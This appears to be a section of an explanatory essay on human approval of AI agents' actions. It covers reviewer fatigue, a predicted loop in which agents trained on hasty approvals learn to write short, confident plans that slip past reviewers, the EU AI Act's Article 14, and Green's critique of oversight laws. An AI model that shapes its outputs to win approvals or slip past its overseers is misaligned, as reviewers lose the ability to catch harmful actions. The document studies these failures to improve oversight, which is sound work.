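*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers build agents is largely why people oversee them badly. The user wants to finish a task but also has to check that the agent's actions are safe. To judge one request properly, the user has to keep track of the plan, the earlier actions and the tools involved, and the agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. Approving requests without reading them is the easiest way to keep the work moving.

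Mitchell and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse with use because, as Bainbridge warned, reviewers lose skills they don't practise.

If developers also train the agent on reviewers' approvals, careless approvals can make the agent worse. A tired reviewer may approve a short, confident plan sooner than a long one that admits its risks. Training on those approvals would make the agent write more short, confident plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The approval rate would rise as the quality of the plans fell, as happened with the chatbots' reward models.

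This is a position paper, and its evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts of using AI. The drop in the testers' catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent supports the claim about fatigue within a session, but it doesn't show that reviewers lose skills over months. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction that nobody has yet demonstrated in a deployed agent.

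They suggest changes to both software design and working conditions. Developers could group related changes into one approval request, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and have users record their own view before they see the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding them for output alone. Nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

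Some of these ideas have more support than others. Recording their own answers first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Planting known errors in the agent's output is more promising, because it measures whether a reviewer is still paying attention. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 200 requests a day sees about one harmful action a week. If the employer also plants two harmless imitations a day, it has 40 results after four working weeks. If the reviewer caught 10, the estimated catch rate would be 25 per cent, with a range of 14 to 40 per cent allowing for chance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff.

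Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine only returns results, while an agent acts. The second is that better explanations would help. The paper agrees, but argues that people often don't read explanations and that no explanation relieves the fatigue of a long shift. The third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated.

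The last reply seems unconvincing, because an automatic check doesn't have to be perfect to replace a reviewer who misses six of every seven dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their remedies, but only as a supplement to human review. In Anthropic's experiment, human review added almost nothing to the automatic check.

### When approval is worth the trouble

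Approval works better when requests are rare and the action is hard to undo. Suppose an agent running an online shop asks once a week to delete old customer records, one request in 100 is a mistake, and each mistake costs 50,000 dollars. The expected loss per request is 500 dollars. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each request, at a cost of 10 dollars, and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes saves an average of 400 dollars per request before subtracting the cost of the review.

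An agent must ask for approval before it does something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking afterward "notification rather than control". *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the request should also show whether the user could undo the action. The same command may delete a file that has a backup or the only copy of a file, but only the second deletion deserves a long review.

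Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste and not danger, but a user who asks for a different plan has read the first one. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the mode for all his coding but switches back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

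Approval also establishes who is responsible for an action. If an agent pays a supplier 80,000 dollars, the company, its auditors and the supplier may all need to know who authorised the payment, and they can find out from the finance manager's recorded approval. This is a good reason to require approval even if the manager rarely finds a mistake. But holding the manager responsible is fair only if the request gives them enough information and time to refuse. Otherwise the manager becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

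### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that rejects job applications would normally be covered, but an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build in the means of oversight where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

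Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions, and to stop it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Stopping safely is harder for an agent than for a machine tool. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in neither.

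Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person on the loop may be enough, without approving every action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for policing and border control.

The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest goal, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that this duty will be hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and does too little to address how design and working conditions cause the bias.

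An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. A reviewer with the legal authority to stop an agent may still hesitate if each stop counts against a productivity target. McClune's less serious complaint, that nobody has explained how to comply with the Act, is exaggerated, because AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14.

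### Green's objection

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks such laws rest on the false assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on this assumption, but Green found that most research suggests it is wrong.

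People make mistakes both by accepting a system's output and by overriding it. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

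Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if it can change one, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about errors and bias. The promise of oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the algorithm. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen a system that he said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

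Green proposes that a government agency should have to pass a two-stage test before it uses an algorithm for an important decision. First, the agency must show in writing that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision, and that experiments support any human oversight it plans. The experiments would start with laypeople and move on to the officials who will oversee the algorithm. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

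Green accepts that oversight can improve to some extent, citing experiments in which people did better after making a preliminary decision of their own. But he doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem, because organisations adopt algorithms that outperform people and then ask those same people to check them. He adds that even perfect oversight would not justify an algorithm whose purpose is unjust.

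Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that oversight is unreliable but thinks critics focus too much on one person and one machine. In her view, good oversight depends on whether reviewers can consult colleagues, work with the developers and hear from the people their decisions affect. This is plausible for a welfare office, where a caseworker can ask about an odd result, but such support would help much less when a developer answers an agent's request in two seconds.

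Agents' actions may be easier to judge than the predictions in Green's evidence, because a programmer can see that a command deletes a database, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Even so, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on a reviewer. On that evidence, asking a person to approve every command would fail the first stage of the test. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on approving only plans or irreversible actions.
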